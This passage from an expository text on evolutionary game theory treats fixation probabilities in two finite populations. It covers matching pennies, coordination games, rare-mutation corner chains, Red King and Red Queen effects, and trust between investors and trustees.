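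Penalties barely above the gain from crime also eliminated crime, but for a different reason. At these penalties, the orbit passes close to the edge where every inspector inspects, so the inspectors fix there first and crime is no longer profitable. Crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

Ishikawa and Fontanari attribute the effect of high penalties partly to the number by which they divide all payoff differences, since a larger divisor slows the inspectors. But it slows the citizens by the same factor, and it doesn't appear in the paper's formula for the orbits. The ratio of the citizens' payoff differences to the inspectors' is a better explanation. The simulations don't isolate the effect of stakes, because the inspectors were also outnumbered ten to one, which makes them faster.

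A similar pattern in biology is the Red King effect, in which the more slowly evolving of two cooperating species gets the larger share of the benefits. It is the opposite of the Red Queen effect, in which faster evolution helps a species keep up with its opponents. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) found in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that the advantage can shift to the faster species when more than two individuals take part in each interaction.

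*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) reports a Red King effect in a model of how researchers share authorship. Junior researchers have less to lose from a failed collaboration, so they adapt more slowly and move the system towards the norm they prefer. That game has several stable norms, and the speeds help determine which one the populations reach. Matching pennies has no stable outcome that favours the slower side, which wins only because chance removes a strategy from the faster side. The faster side can then no longer respond.

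Vieira and Fontanari conclude that, in disinformation, subtle manipulation with low stakes works better in the long run than high-stakes deception. The model gives only weak support for this. In it, stakes affect only the speed of copying, and the slower side's win is permanent only because nobody can reintroduce a lost strategy. If all receivers have become believers and all senders liars, a single newcomer who disbelieves would do better than every other receiver, and the cycle would start again.

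## Games with pure equilibria: coordination and dominance

In a coordination game, or a game with a dominant strategy, selection pushes the state towards a corner where neither population gains by switching strategy. Fixation is then fast, and in large populations the starting shares of the strategies nearly always determine the outcome. Chance still matters when populations are small, when selection is weak, or when the start lies close to the boundary between two outcomes. In matching pennies, by contrast, one population can always gain by switching, so selection keeps changing the state.

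### The line between two basins

In the couple's game, where the two sides earn 2 and 1 if they meet at A, 1 and 2 if they meet at B and nothing otherwise, the payoff advantage of A is 3y − 1 in the first population and 3x − 2 in the second, and the adjusted replicator equations are

dx/dt = w x(1 − x)(3y − 1)/f
dy/dt = w y(1 − y)(3x − 2)/g.

Both rates are zero at the mixed equilibrium x = 2/3, y = 1/3. This point is a saddle, so paths approach it along one direction and leave it along another. The paths that lead into it form the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

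Here the boundary is the straight line x + y = 1. On this line, both populations have the same mean payoff, 3x(1 − x), and x and y change at equal and opposite rates, so their sum stays at 1 as the state approaches the saddle. The populations end at (1, 1) from any mixed state above the line and at (0, 0) from any mixed state below it. In most coordination games the boundary is curved.

The game is easier to calculate with in its symmetric version, where both sides earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. The saddle then moves to (1/2, 1/2), but the boundary is still x + y = 1.

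### How noise blurs the line

Let s = x + y − 1 measure how far the state is from the line. Near the saddle of the symmetric game, the Langevin equations reduce to

ds/dt = λs + noise with variance 1/N per generation, where λ = w/(2 − w).

Selection magnifies any distance from the line, while the difference x − y shrinks at the same rate and soon stops mattering. Let φ(s) be the probability that the process ends at (1, 1). Its average must stay the same from one moment to the next, so

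λsφ′ + φ″/(2N) = 0.

φ′ is proportional to exp(−λNs²), a bell curve centered on the line, so φ is a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation 1/√(2λN). The table gives this standard deviation for w = 0.3, and the chance of ending at (1, 1) from a start slightly above the line.

| Members of each population | Width of the transition | Chance of (1, 1) from x = y = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 63% |
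| 100 | 0.17 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | More than 99.9999% |

Halving the width of the transition takes four times as many individuals. With 30 in each population, the transition covers much of the square, and the calculation is only a rough guide because it leaves out the mismatched corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Small populations sometimes end at these corners, as a third of runs did in the example with N = 2.

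A single population behaves similarly. *Recent Developments of Evolutionary Game Theory in Finite Populations* (Ohtsuki, 2012) gives a formula for coordination games under the Fermi rule, and its curve is also S-shaped, with a width that shrinks as 1/√(wN).

### Why fixation takes only ln N generations

Suppose the state starts clearly below the line in the symmetric game. Once B is common in both populations, an A-player has fitness close to 1 − w and a B-player close to 1, so the share of A shrinks by a factor of e every 1/w generations. The share falls to 1/N, a single individual, after about (ln N)/w generations, and chance removes the last few carriers soon afterwards. At w = 0.3, (ln N)/w is 15 generations for N = 100, 31 for N = 10,000 and 46 for N = 1,000,000. Under neutral evolution, fixation would take a time proportional to N.

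Starting exactly at the saddle adds only another term of order ln N to the fixation time. Chance first moves the state about 1/√N away from the line between the two basins of attraction. Selection then increases this distance exponentially, and it reaches order 1 after roughly (ln N)/(2λ) generations.

Antal and Scheuring found that a lone mutant that takes over a single population of size N does so in about N ln N steps, or ln N generations, if at least one pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. The time rises to N^(3/2) steps, or √N generations, if strategies A and B earn the same against one of the two strategies but not against the other.

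A tie can slow fixation even more when there are two populations. In the game between investors and trustees, selection stops acting on trustees once nobody invests. The formula Lim uses then gives a lone honest trustee the neutral fixation probability, 1/N. The trustees' mix drifts for a time proportional to N, because nothing within their population can break the tie.

Nicole and colleagues used the linear pairwise comparison rule and solved linear equations for the mean fixation time from every starting state with N = 30. They did this for matching pennies, for a game with a dominant strategy, and for a coordination game. In simulations of the dominance game, the time from an even start grew in proportion to ln N, as expected. They predict the same growth for the coordination game but did not test it. Their results do not include the probability of reaching each corner.

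Memory loss, which favours the rarer strategy, slows fixation here too. In the dominance game, it moves the stable point from the corner into the interior, so the fixation time grows approximately exponentially with N. In the coordination game, the two stable points move inwards as memory loss increases, and at a critical strength they merge with the saddle into one stable mixture.

### How often the worse strategy wins

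In the game with a dominant strategy, the edge formula applies to the first population from every state, with fitness 1 for A and 1 − w for B. If both strategies start with N/2 carriers, B takes over the first population with probability

1/(1 + (1 − w)^(−N/2)).

| Members of the population | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| 100 | 38% | 0.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
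| 1,000 | 0.7% | 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |

The worse strategy reaches fixation nearly half the time if wN is well below 1, and its chance falls exponentially with wN once wN is large. If i members carry A at the start, B reaches fixation with probability close to (1 − w)^i, because the lineages of all i must die out even though selection favors them.

In other dominance games, the size of A's advantage varies with the mix of strategies in the other population. A's smallest possible advantage gives an upper limit on the chance that B reaches fixation. This limit is useful because, unlike in matching pennies, the advantage never changes sign.

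### The weak-selection calculation, step by step

When wN is small, every corner remains likely, so it is useful to calculate how much selection shifts each corner's probability from its neutral value. For the corner (1, 1), the neutral probability is xy.

The product xy is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, so the probability P of ending at (1, 1) equals the average final value of xy. That is the starting value plus the sum of all the average changes along the way. Under neutral evolution these changes are zero. With weak selection, a step raises x on average by

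w x(1 − x) Δ₁(y)/(2N),

where Δ₁(y) is again the payoff advantage of A in the first population. It therefore raises xy by y times this amount. The second population contributes a similar term with Δ₂(x). Adding up over all steps gives

P ≈ xy + (w/2N) × [sum of x(1 − x)yΔ₁(y) + sum of y(1 − y)xΔ₂(x)].

Since w already multiplies the sums, we can evaluate them along neutral paths and ignore the effect of selection on the paths themselves.

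In a neutral step, x(1 − x)y falls on average by a fraction 1/N² of its value. It ends at zero, so its expected sum over all steps is N² times its starting value. If Δ₁ is constant, the first population therefore contributes (wN/2) x(1 − x)yΔ₁, with x and y at their starting values.

If Δ₁ depends on y, we also need the sum of x(1 − x)y². This quantity changes by x(1 − x)(y − 2y²)/N² in an average neutral step, and it also ends at zero. Solving for its sum gives N²x(1 − x)y(1 + y)/2. The extra factor of y has thus contributed (1 + y)/2, which is the average share of A that the first population faces, weighted by how much each step matters. Because Δ₁ is a linear function, we can simply evaluate it at this share. This is where the midpoints in the first-order formula come from:

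P ≈ xy + (wN/2) xy [(1 − x)Δ₁((1 + y)/2) + (1 − y)Δ₂((1 + x)/2)].

For the symmetric coordination game with an even start, P is approximately 1/4 + wN/16. With N = 2 and w = 0.5, this gives 0.31, while the exact value is 1/3.

If only the first population's outcome matters, the factor y drops out, and the same method gives x + (wN/2) x(1 − x)Δ₁(y) as the probability that this population fixes A. The average share it faces is then the current share, y. For much more general models, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* shows that a first-order expansion reduces the computation needed for fixation probabilities from exponential to polynomial in the population size.

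### The one-third law and its counterpart

The best-known result for coordination games in a single population is the one-third law. Suppose a lone A-player appears in a large population of size N in which everyone else plays B, and A does better than B only once A's share exceeds a threshold x*. Under weak selection, A takes over with probability above 1/N if x* is below 1/3.

In one population, the average share of A, weighted as in the calculation above, is (1 + x)/3 instead of (1 + y)/2. For a lone mutant, x is close to zero, so the average is about 1/3. It is this low because most mutant lineages die out early, which gives low shares of A a large weight. The mutant therefore has an overall advantage if A earns more than B when a third of the population plays A.

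Ohtsuki's review gives an example in which two A-players earn k each, two B-players earn 1 each and mismatched players earn nothing. The threshold is x* = 1/(k + 1), so the law requires k > 2. At k = 1.5, everyone would earn more if all played A than if all played B, but selection still opposes a lone A-player. The review also reports that the law holds for a broad class of update rules, including the Wright-Fisher process. When each individual has two copies of the gene for its strategy, the limit changes to 3/10 if the gene for A is recessive and 2/5 if it is dominant.

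The law relies on selection being very weak. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) points out that the order of the two limits matters when comparing a fixation probability with 1/N. If w stays fixed while N grows, a lone mutant must reach frequency x* against selection, and Antal and Scheuring show that its fixation probability then falls exponentially with N, whatever the value of x*. For example, with w = 0.1, N = 1,000 and k = 3, where the law predicts an advantage, the probability is about 2 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a neutral mutant.

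No such law holds for a lone mutant when there are two populations. If everyone else plays B, an A-player in the first population meets only B-players, however many copies it leaves. Its fitness stays constant and lower than that of the B-players in its own population, so its fixation probability is below 1/N for every population size, selection strength and value of k. In a single population, a mutant can gain an advantage by becoming more common, but here copies of A in the first population don't make A more common in the second.

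The nearest counterpart starts with one A-player in each population. The neutral chance that A takes over both is 1/N², and setting x = y = 1/N in the first-order formula gives

P ≈ (1/N²) × [1 + (wN/2)(Δ₁(1/2) + Δ₂(1/2))]

for large N. Selection helps the pair if A does better than B against an evenly mixed population, adding up the advantages in both roles. So the threshold is one half rather than one third. It is higher because success in the first population counts only if A also takes over the second, which gives more weight to runs in which A becomes common there. In the example with payoffs k and 1, selection favours the pair whenever k > 1. That is a weak advantage in practice, since with 100 members in each population the neutral chance is only 1 in 10,000.

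### Which equilibrium weak selection favours

Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki applied their formula for the chance of reaching a given corner to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. They found that evolution favours fairness. The first-order calculation suggests why. Suppose the sum is 10 and half of the responders reject low offers. A proposer who offers 5 keeps 5, while one who offers 2 keeps 8 only half the time, or 4 on average. From an even start, fair proposers therefore take over more often than they would by chance.

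Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki also proposed two concepts of stability based on fixation probabilities, one of which works as a criterion for choosing between equilibria. Sekiguchi (2023), in *Fixation Probabilities of Strategies for Trimatrix Games*, extends the approach to three populations, such as two parties and a mediator, and defines two conditions:

- A combination of strategies is stochastically stable if it reaches fixation more often than under neutral evolution from every starting mix.
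- It is strongly stochastically stable if, in addition, every other combination reaches fixation less often than under neutral evolution.

Sekiguchi proves that in large populations of equal size, an equilibrium is strongly stable only if both of its strategies are dominant, so neither equilibrium of a coordination game is strongly stable. The equilibrium of the game above in which only the first population has a dominant strategy is not strongly stable either, because populations that start near (0, 0) are more likely to fix there than they would be by chance.

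The weaker condition is more informative for coordination games. The bracket in the first-order formula is linear in x and in y, so we only need to check it near the corners of the square. For large N, (A, A) is stochastically stable if it is a strict equilibrium and Δ₁(1/2) + Δ₂(1/2) is positive. The corresponding condition for (B, B) requires a negative sum, so except in ties, exactly one of the two equilibria satisfies its condition.

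In the couple's game the sum is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so neither equilibrium has an advantage. If the first population earned 3 instead of 2 at (A, A), the sum would be 1/2 and selection would favour (A, A).

This criterion differs from risk dominance, the standard criterion in economics, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. Both use the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone from an equilibrium, but risk dominance multiplies the two losses, while the first-order condition adds them. If the losses are 7 and 1 at (A, A), and 3 and 3 at (B, B), the sums are 8 and 6, which favours (A, A), but the products are 7 and 9, which favours (B, B). In a single population, both players have the same loss at each equilibrium, so the two criteria agree.

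Sekiguchi's three-population result agrees with this calculation. From an even start, a player's payoff has weight 7 if both partners play the strategies in question, 2 for each case in which only one deviates, and 1 if both do. A given partner therefore plays the strategy in question with a total weight of 9 out of 12, or three quarters, which equals (1 + y)/2 at y = 1/2. When the third population becomes very small, the weights that involve its deviation vanish and the other two approach 3 and 1, as in the two-population formula.

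### Races between two populations

Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2016), in *Fixation probabilities of evolutionary coordination games on two coupled populations*, study a model in which individuals play a coordination game against everybody in their own population and everybody in the other one. Payoffs from the other population are multiplied by a coupling strength. If the coupling becomes very strong, the games within each population stop mattering and the model becomes a bimatrix game. Both populations update in each step by the Moran process with exponential fitness.

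When the coupling between the populations is weak, all four corners can be stable. One population can stay all-A while the other stays all-B, because the members of each still match one another. In a pure bimatrix coordination game, individuals can only match members of the other population, so a mismatched corner is never stable.

The main example has 1,000 individuals in each population and very strong selection. An A-player in the second population has an advantage of 0.9 over B when everyone in its own population plays A, and a disadvantage equal to the coupling strength when everyone in the other population plays B. The mismatched corner, where the first population plays B and the second plays A, therefore becomes unstable when the coupling exceeds 0.9. Zhang and colleagues start the first population with 60% A-players, which is too few to sustain A, so it moves towards B.

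If the second population starts with a large majority of A-players, the result is a race. At first selection removes its few B-players. But if any of them survive until A has become rare enough in the first population, B becomes the better strategy and takes over the second population too. Let x₀ be the initial share of A in the first population and x′ the share at which the advantage switches. When selection is very strong, both A in the first population and B in the second decline by simple random replacement, at the same rate per carrier. Each B-player's line therefore dies out in time with probability 1 − x′/x₀, and the second population fixes A with probability

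(1 − x′/x₀)ⁿ,

where n is its initial number of B-players. At a coupling strength of 1.2, x′ is about 0.13. One initial B-player then leaves A a 78% chance of fixation, but ten leave it only 8%. The simulations agree with the formula.

In isolation, the second population would switch almost abruptly from fixing B to fixing A as the initial share of A passes 53%. In the race the switch is gradual, even with 1,000 individuals and strong selection, because the outcome depends on the number of rare B-players, not their share.

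A pure bimatrix game can produce a similar race. In the game with a dominant strategy, the first population always does better with A, and the second does better by matching the first. Suppose 2% of the first population and 10% of the second start with A. Selection in the second population works against A until A reaches one half in the first. Under the standard replicator equations, the odds of A in the second population are multiplied by 4x₀(1 − x₀) before they recover, where x₀ is the initial share of A in the first population. Here that factor is about 0.08, whatever the selection strength, so A's share in the second population drops to about 0.9%.

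In populations of 10,000, that leaves 86 A-players in the second population, and the process almost certainly continues to (1, 1). In populations of 100, it leaves less than one, so the second population often loses A just before A becomes the better strategy. If A still takes over the first population, the process ends at (1, 0). This corner isn't an equilibrium, because everyone in the second population earns 0 there and a single A-player would earn 1.

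## Rare mutations and populations of unequal size

A corner traps the process only if a strategy that has disappeared cannot return. In practice it often can, because a gene mutates, a newcomer arrives with other habits, or someone tries the alternative. Let the mutation rate u be the probability that a copy carries the other strategy instead of its parent's. If u is above zero, the process can leave any corner, and the important quantity is how much time it spends at each one.

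### A chain of four corners

When each population has only one type and the mutation rate u is very small, a long time passes before a mutant appears in one of the populations. The process is then on an edge, where the edge formula gives the mutant's chance of taking over. The process moves to a neighbouring corner if the mutant type takes over and returns to its original corner if it dies out. One of these normally happens long before the next mutant appears.

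Veller and Hayward prove that this picture becomes exact as the mutation rate goes to zero. The share of time that the full process spends at each corner approaches the share in a Markov chain whose only states are the corners. That chain has no diagonal moves, because they would need a successful mutant in each population. With more strategies, using only the corners greatly reduces the number of states. Two populations of 20 with four strategies each have about three million possible states but only 16 corners.

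A population of N produces Nu mutants per generation, so it jumps to the mutant's strategy at a rate of Nu times the mutant's fixation probability.

In matching pennies with N = 10 and w = 0.3, the first population wins every encounter at the corner (1, 1). A B-mutant in the second population wins its encounters and takes over with probability 0.60, while a B-mutant in the first population loses its encounters and takes over with probability 0.00016. The process therefore goes to (1, 0) about 3,800 times as often as to (0, 1). By symmetry, the same odds hold at every corner, so the chain almost always moves clockwise around the square. With u = 0.0001, it stays at each corner for about 1,700 generations, and a full lap takes about 6,700.

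A chain like this has a stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, wherever it started. By symmetry, this chain spends a quarter of its time at each corner. The average of x over time is therefore 1/2, the same as at the mixed equilibrium, although the first population is almost never mixed.

### The couple's game, solved

In the coordination game between the couple, the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0) are equilibria, and the process leaves them only when a worse strategy takes over by chance. At the corner (1, 0) each side goes to its own favourite place and misses the other, and at (0, 1) each goes to the other's favourite. These are the fixation probabilities of a single mutant for N = 10 and w = 0.1:

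| Jump | Probability | Probability of the reverse jump |
|---|---|---|
| From either equilibrium to (1, 0) | 0.059 | 0.154 |
| From either equilibrium to (0, 1) | 0.035 | 0.210 |

To find the stationary distribution, suppose the flows in the two directions between each pair of neighbouring corners balance. The time spent at (1, 1) times 0.059 then equals the time spent at (1, 0) times 0.154, so (1, 0) gets 0.387 times as much time as (1, 1). The same reasoning gives (0, 1) a weight of 0.164. Going round the square the other way gives the same numbers, so the flows can all balance at once.

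In general, if the favoured strategy is r times as fit as the other, the favoured jump is r^(N−1) times as likely as its reverse, by the edge formula. The two mismatched corners therefore have weights (1 − w)^(N−1) and ((1 − w)/(1 + w))^(N−1), relative to 1 for each equilibrium. Veller and Hayward derived this distribution for the same game, in slightly different notation.

| Members of each population | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
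|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 20 | 46% | 46% | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

These weights don't depend on the mutation rates, even if the two populations have different ones. A jump along an edge and its reverse both happen in the same population, so its mutation rate cancels when the two flows balance. In matching pennies, nearly all the flows go clockwise, so they can't balance edge by edge, and mutation rates matter a great deal, as the unequal populations below show.

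With u = 0.0001, the populations of 10 leave an equilibrium after about 11,000 generations on average. Populations of 100 take about 34 million generations, so their stationary distribution is of little use for predicting what one could observe.

### More than two strategies

Veller and Hayward also use the method on games where the usual theory gives little guidance. One is a signalling game in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver acts on the sender's message. It has equilibria in which the messages carry full, partial or no information. In populations of 100, the equilibrium that prevailed was broadly the most informative one that the conflict of interest between sender and receiver allowed.

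Their other example is the beer-quiche game. The first player is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise a wimp, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The second player sees this choice and decides whether to fight. In the equilibrium that economists usually consider reasonable, both types drink beer and the second player would fight only a quiche-eater. But as long as nobody eats quiche, second players who never fight do just as well, and they can take over by chance. Wimps can then safely eat quiche, which makes it worthwhile to fight quiche-eaters again, and the wimps return to beer. In populations smaller than 20, the most common corner was on this loop and was not an equilibrium.

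Researchers now use the same kind of chain to rank AI systems that play games. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) treat each player slot as a population and each competing system as a strategy. They build the corner chain with fixation probabilities under the Fermi rule, then rank combinations of systems by their share of the stationary distribution. They applied the method to versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, among others, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) builds on it.

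### How rare mutation has to be

The chain assumes that each mutant disappears or takes over before the next one appears. Veller and Hayward give a rule of thumb for when this holds. A mutant takes at most about aN generations to disappear or take over, where a is a constant near 1. Two populations together produce 2Nu mutants per generation, so the chance of a second one in that time is about 2auN². With a = 1, keeping this chance below 5% requires a mutation rate u below 0.025/N², or 2.5 in a million for N = 100. The mutation rate at a single position in human DNA is about one in 100 million per generation, so the condition holds up to about N = 1,500.

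That limit on the mutation rate u is probably stricter than most games need. In single populations, a limit of order 1/(N ln N) is enough unless the game has a stable mixture of strategies, and for N = 100 that is about 0.002. Lim simulated a trust game with 50 investors and 10 trustees. Both populations were fixed 98% of the time at u = 0.0001, 82% at 0.001 and only 15% at 0.01. Counting all 60 individuals together, 1/(N ln N) is 0.004, which is consistent with these results. Even at u = 0.01, the chain predicted well which corners the process visited during the 15% of the time when both populations were fixed.

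Matching pennies under the Moran rule is the hard case because a mutant can appear in one population while the other is still changing. Both populations are then mixed, and if the state moves away from the edges, the inward pull can keep it in the interior for an exponentially long time.

For a rough estimate of the effect, take two populations of 1,000 with w = 0.3 and u = 10⁻⁸, which easily satisfy the rule of thumb. The process leaves a corner about every 170,000 generations, and the successful mutant then needs about 16 generations to take over. In about one of every 6,000 takeovers, a mutant appears in the other population before the takeover is complete. If one in ten of these overlaps leads into the interior, the process gets there about once every 10 billion generations. Coexistence at this size lasts on the order of a trillion generations, so the populations would spend nearly all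 their time in the interior, and the four-corner chain would describe only the small remainder.

By analogy with single populations, Veller and Hayward expect a mutation rate of order e^(−N)/(2√N) to be low enough for matching pennies. For N = 100 that is about 10⁻⁴⁵, lower than any real mutation rate. This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary for this game, because at w = 0.3 the coexistence time grows only as e^(N/35). Under the local update, all four strategies coexist for only about N/4 generations, so the ordinary rule of thumb is enough.

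### When one side evolves faster

So far both populations have had the same size, selection strength, mutation rate and generation time, which is rare in nature. Parasites usually outnumber their hosts and reproduce faster. Selection strength can differ too, since a rabbit that loses a chase dies while a fox that loses one only misses a meal.

In matching pennies, every jump of the chain turns a corner where the first population wins into one where it loses, or the reverse. The two kinds of corner therefore have to exchange equal flows. Let m₁ and m₂ be the rates at which mutants appear in the two populations, equal to population size times mutation rate divided by generation time. Let ρ⁺ be the fixation probability of a mutant that turns losing into winning and ρ⁻ that of one that does the opposite. Then

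(time first wins) / (time first loses) = (m₁ρ₁⁺ + m₂ρ₂⁻) / (m₂ρ₂⁺ + m₁ρ₁⁻).

The ρ⁻ terms are usually tiny. What remains is a comparison of how quickly each population escapes from a corner where it is losing. Starting from N = 10 and w = 0.3 on both sides, this gives:

| Change | Share of time the first population wins |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| First mutates ten times as often | 91% |
| First has a tenth of the generation time | 91% |
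| First has 100 members instead of 10 | 91% |
| Second has w = 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 74% |

Veller and colleagues prove that, when mutations are rare, each of the four advantages helps a population in matching pennies, which they treat as a model of hosts and parasites. A larger population gains because it produces more mutants, and stronger selection helps because a useful mutant is less likely to disappear by chance. This Red Queen effect holds for both the Moran and Wright-Fisher processes.

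This is also the opposite of the result under imitation without mutation, where the slower population usually won. With mutation, a lost strategy comes back, and the population that recovers it sooner spends less time losing. Whether the faster or slower population does better therefore depends on the length of the period considered. If no mutant appears in that period, the first fixation decides the outcome. Otherwise, the rate of recovery does.

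The result holds when mutation is fairly frequent, though the slower population's disadvantage shrinks. Veller and colleagues calculated the full stationary distribution for two populations of 50, the first with ten times the generation time of the second. The chain predicts that the first population wins 9% of the time. In the full process, the state was in the quarters of the square around that population's winning corners 10% of the time at a mutation rate of 0.0001 and 27% of the time at 0.01.

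For populations of this size, the starting state stops mattering after 100 to 1,000 generations. Under strong selection, this time gets shorter as populations grow, because larger populations produce useful mutants more often. The stationary distribution is therefore relevant in practice if mutation is rare enough for the chain to apply.

### The Red King in coordination games

The answer is different for the couple's game, and it changes with time. Veller and colleagues study a version in which both sides earn k at (0, 1), the corner where each goes to the other's favourite. In the couple's game k is 0. The game models partnerships in which both sides gain from dividing the work but disagree about who should do what.

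Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann, who introduced the Red King effect in 2003, analysed this game in infinite populations. If k is above 1, the slower population's favourite equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, and if k is below 1, the faster population's does. Over 50 generations, Veller and colleagues found much the same in finite populations. Then they looked at the long run, with rare mutations, and several of the effects vanished or reversed. For k well below 1, the effect of raising one population's parameter on that population is:

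| Raised parameter | Matching pennies, long run | Coordination, first 50 generations | Coordination, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Speed of reproduction | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Selection strength | Helps | Helps | Harms |
| Population size | Helps | Helps | Harms |

The short-run results come from calculations for particular parameter values, while the long-run results are exact in the limit of rare mutation. When k is above 1/(1 + w), under their definition of w, stronger selection and larger size harm a population in the short run but help it in the long run.

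The reversal comes from how the process moves between equilibria. It has to pass through a mismatched corner, and the first of the two jumps goes against selection. When k is small, the usual route is through (1, 0). Leaving (1, 1), which is better for the first population, requires the second population to make the unfavourable jump. Leaving (0, 0), which is better for the second, requires the first to make it. A population under weak selection makes unfavourable jumps more easily, so the process readily leaves the equilibrium that is worse for that population but tends to stay in the one that is worse for the other.

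If we neglect the other route, the balance of flows gives the size of the effect:

(time at (1, 1)) / (time at (0, 0)) = r₂^(N₂−1) / r₁^(N₁−1),

where r₁ and r₂ are the fitness ratios between the better and the worse strategy at (1, 0). With w = 0.1, 100 members in the first population and 110 in the second, the ratio is (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9. Ten extra members cost the second population a lot.

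When k is large, the route through (0, 1) is easier. On this route, each population must make the unfavourable jump to leave its own favourite equilibrium, so weak selection is a disadvantage. In an example by Veller and colleagues, both populations have 100 members and a selection strength of 0.15. Raising the first population's selection strength to 0.16 increases the ratio of time it spends at its favourite equilibrium to time at the other by 35% when k = 1.5, but decreases it by 30% when k = 0.8. Differences in mutation rate or generation time spanning ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect in the same model.

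These long-run effects appear only in small populations or under weak selection. The time to reach the stationary distribution grows exponentially with selection strength times population size, so large populations under strong selection stay at the first equilibrium they reach. Even populations of 50 with moderate parameters took 1,000 to 10,000 generations to reach the stationary distribution. Veller and colleagues point out that a rate that benefits a population need not spread within it. Slow reproduction might help the population as a whole, even though each member would do better by reproducing faster.

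### Trust between investors and trustees

Lim uses unequal populations to explain why people are trusting and trustworthy in a one-shot trust game. In this game, an investor with one unit of money transfers a fraction p of it, the transfer is tripled, and the trustee returns a fraction r of the tripled amount. (Here r measures trustworthiness, not a fitness ratio.) The investor ends up with 1 − p + 3pr and the trustee with 3p(1 − r). Selfish players would send and return nothing, but people in experiments send and return substantial amounts.

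In the model, p and r each take one of 11 values from 0 to 1, which makes 121 corners. Fitness is 1 + β × payoff, so β plays the part of w/(1 − w). The baseline has 50 investors and 50 trustees, β = 0.05 on both sides and u = 0.001. Its most common corners have trustees who return nothing. Then Lim changed one parameter at a time:

| Investors | Trustees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 | Full trust and nearly full trustworthiness are the most common combination |
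| β = 0.005 | β = 0.05 | Little change from the baseline |
| 250 members | 25 members | Several peaks, one with full trust and middling to high trustworthiness |
| 25 members | 250 members | Less trustworthiness than in the baseline |

In both favourable cases, average trust and trustworthiness rose to about the middle of the range. Tenfold differences in the ratio of mutation rate to generation time made little difference to these averages. (Only the ratio matters, because the two enter the chain together.)

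Investors gain from sending money whenever trustees return more than a third. If selection on investors is strong, they trust fully when trustees return more than this and not at all when they return less. Trustees always gain from returning less, but if selection on them is weak enough, their trustworthiness drifts almost randomly over the whole range. Trust and trustworthiness are then positively correlated.

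This is a weaker explanation of trust than it may sound. Without selection, trust and trustworthiness would each average one half, so a rise to about one half mostly means that trustees have escaped the selection that would make them selfish. Selection adds the link between trust and trustworthiness. The model can't settle the empirical question of whether real trustees face so little selection pressure, and it is odd to suppose that they care ten times less about their earnings than investors do.

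Selection strength and population size act as one quantity here, as in the weak-selection expansion on an edge. A population replaces its strategy at the rate u times Nρ, where ρ is the fixation probability of a single mutant. If β is small and the mutant earns Δ more than the others, the edge formula becomes

Nρ ≈ z/(1 − e^(−z)), with z = βNΔ.

A larger population produces more mutants, but each is less likely to take over by chance. Under neutral evolution these two effects cancel, so Nρ, the population size times the fixation probability of a single mutant, is 1. Selection changes Nρ only through z, the advantage accumulated over the whole takeover.

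In the baseline, βN is 2.5, so a strategy that earns 1 more replaces its rival 12 times as often as the rival replaces it. When βN is 0.25, the ratio is only 1.3. Lim kept βN at 0.25 for the trustees while varying their number from 10 to 1,000, and the stationary distribution hardly changed. High trust and trustworthiness required βN to be below 1 for trustees and much larger for investors.

### Weak selection with any mutation rate

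The corner chain works for any selection strength, but only when mutation is rare. Ohtsuki derived the stationary distribution of the two-population Moran process for any mutation rate under weak selection. With two strategies in each population, a short calculation gives the average share of each strategy.

Let U be the probability that a copy takes a strategy at random, A or B with equal chances. (This is twice the mutation rate u, since half of these random choices reproduce the parent's strategy.) When the first population replaces a member, two things shift x on average:

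- mutation pulls it towards 1/2, by U(x − 1/2)/N
- selection raises it by (1 − U)w x(1 − x)Δ₁(y)/N, where Δ₁(y) is again the payoff advantage of A

In the long run these must cancel. Because w is already a factor in the second term, we can evaluate the rest under neutral evolution, where x and y are independent, y averages 1/2, and x(1 − x) averages U(N − 1)/(4(1 + U(N − 1))). This gives

average x ≈ 1/2 + (w/4) × (1 − U)(N − 1)/(1 + U(N − 1)) × Δ₁(1/2).

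A is more common than B on average in the first population if it does better than B against an evenly mixed second population. Mutation weakens this effect, and at U = 1/N the shift from 1/2 is about half as large as when mutation is very rare. In matching pennies, Δ₁(1/2) is zero, so the average frequencies stay at 1/2.

Ohtsuki offers the result as a criterion for choosing between equilibria. If the two populations have the same parameters, A–A encounters are more common than B–B encounters when Δ₁(1/2) + Δ₂(1/2) is positive. The sign of the same sum determines which equilibrium weak selection favours without mutation, so the two approaches agree.

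The formula also shows when mutation rates do matter in the couple's game. Each population tends towards its own favourite place, and the one that mutates less does so more strongly, so its favourite equilibrium is more common. Veller and colleagues derive this from Ohtsuki's formula for every k below 1, and the opposite for k above 1. They use the probability of switching strategy in place of U, which is twice as large, but this doesn't affect the direction of the result. With 100 members on each side, w = 0.001, and U = 0.001 in one population and 0.01 in the other, the two kinds of successful meeting differ in frequency by only half a percentage point.
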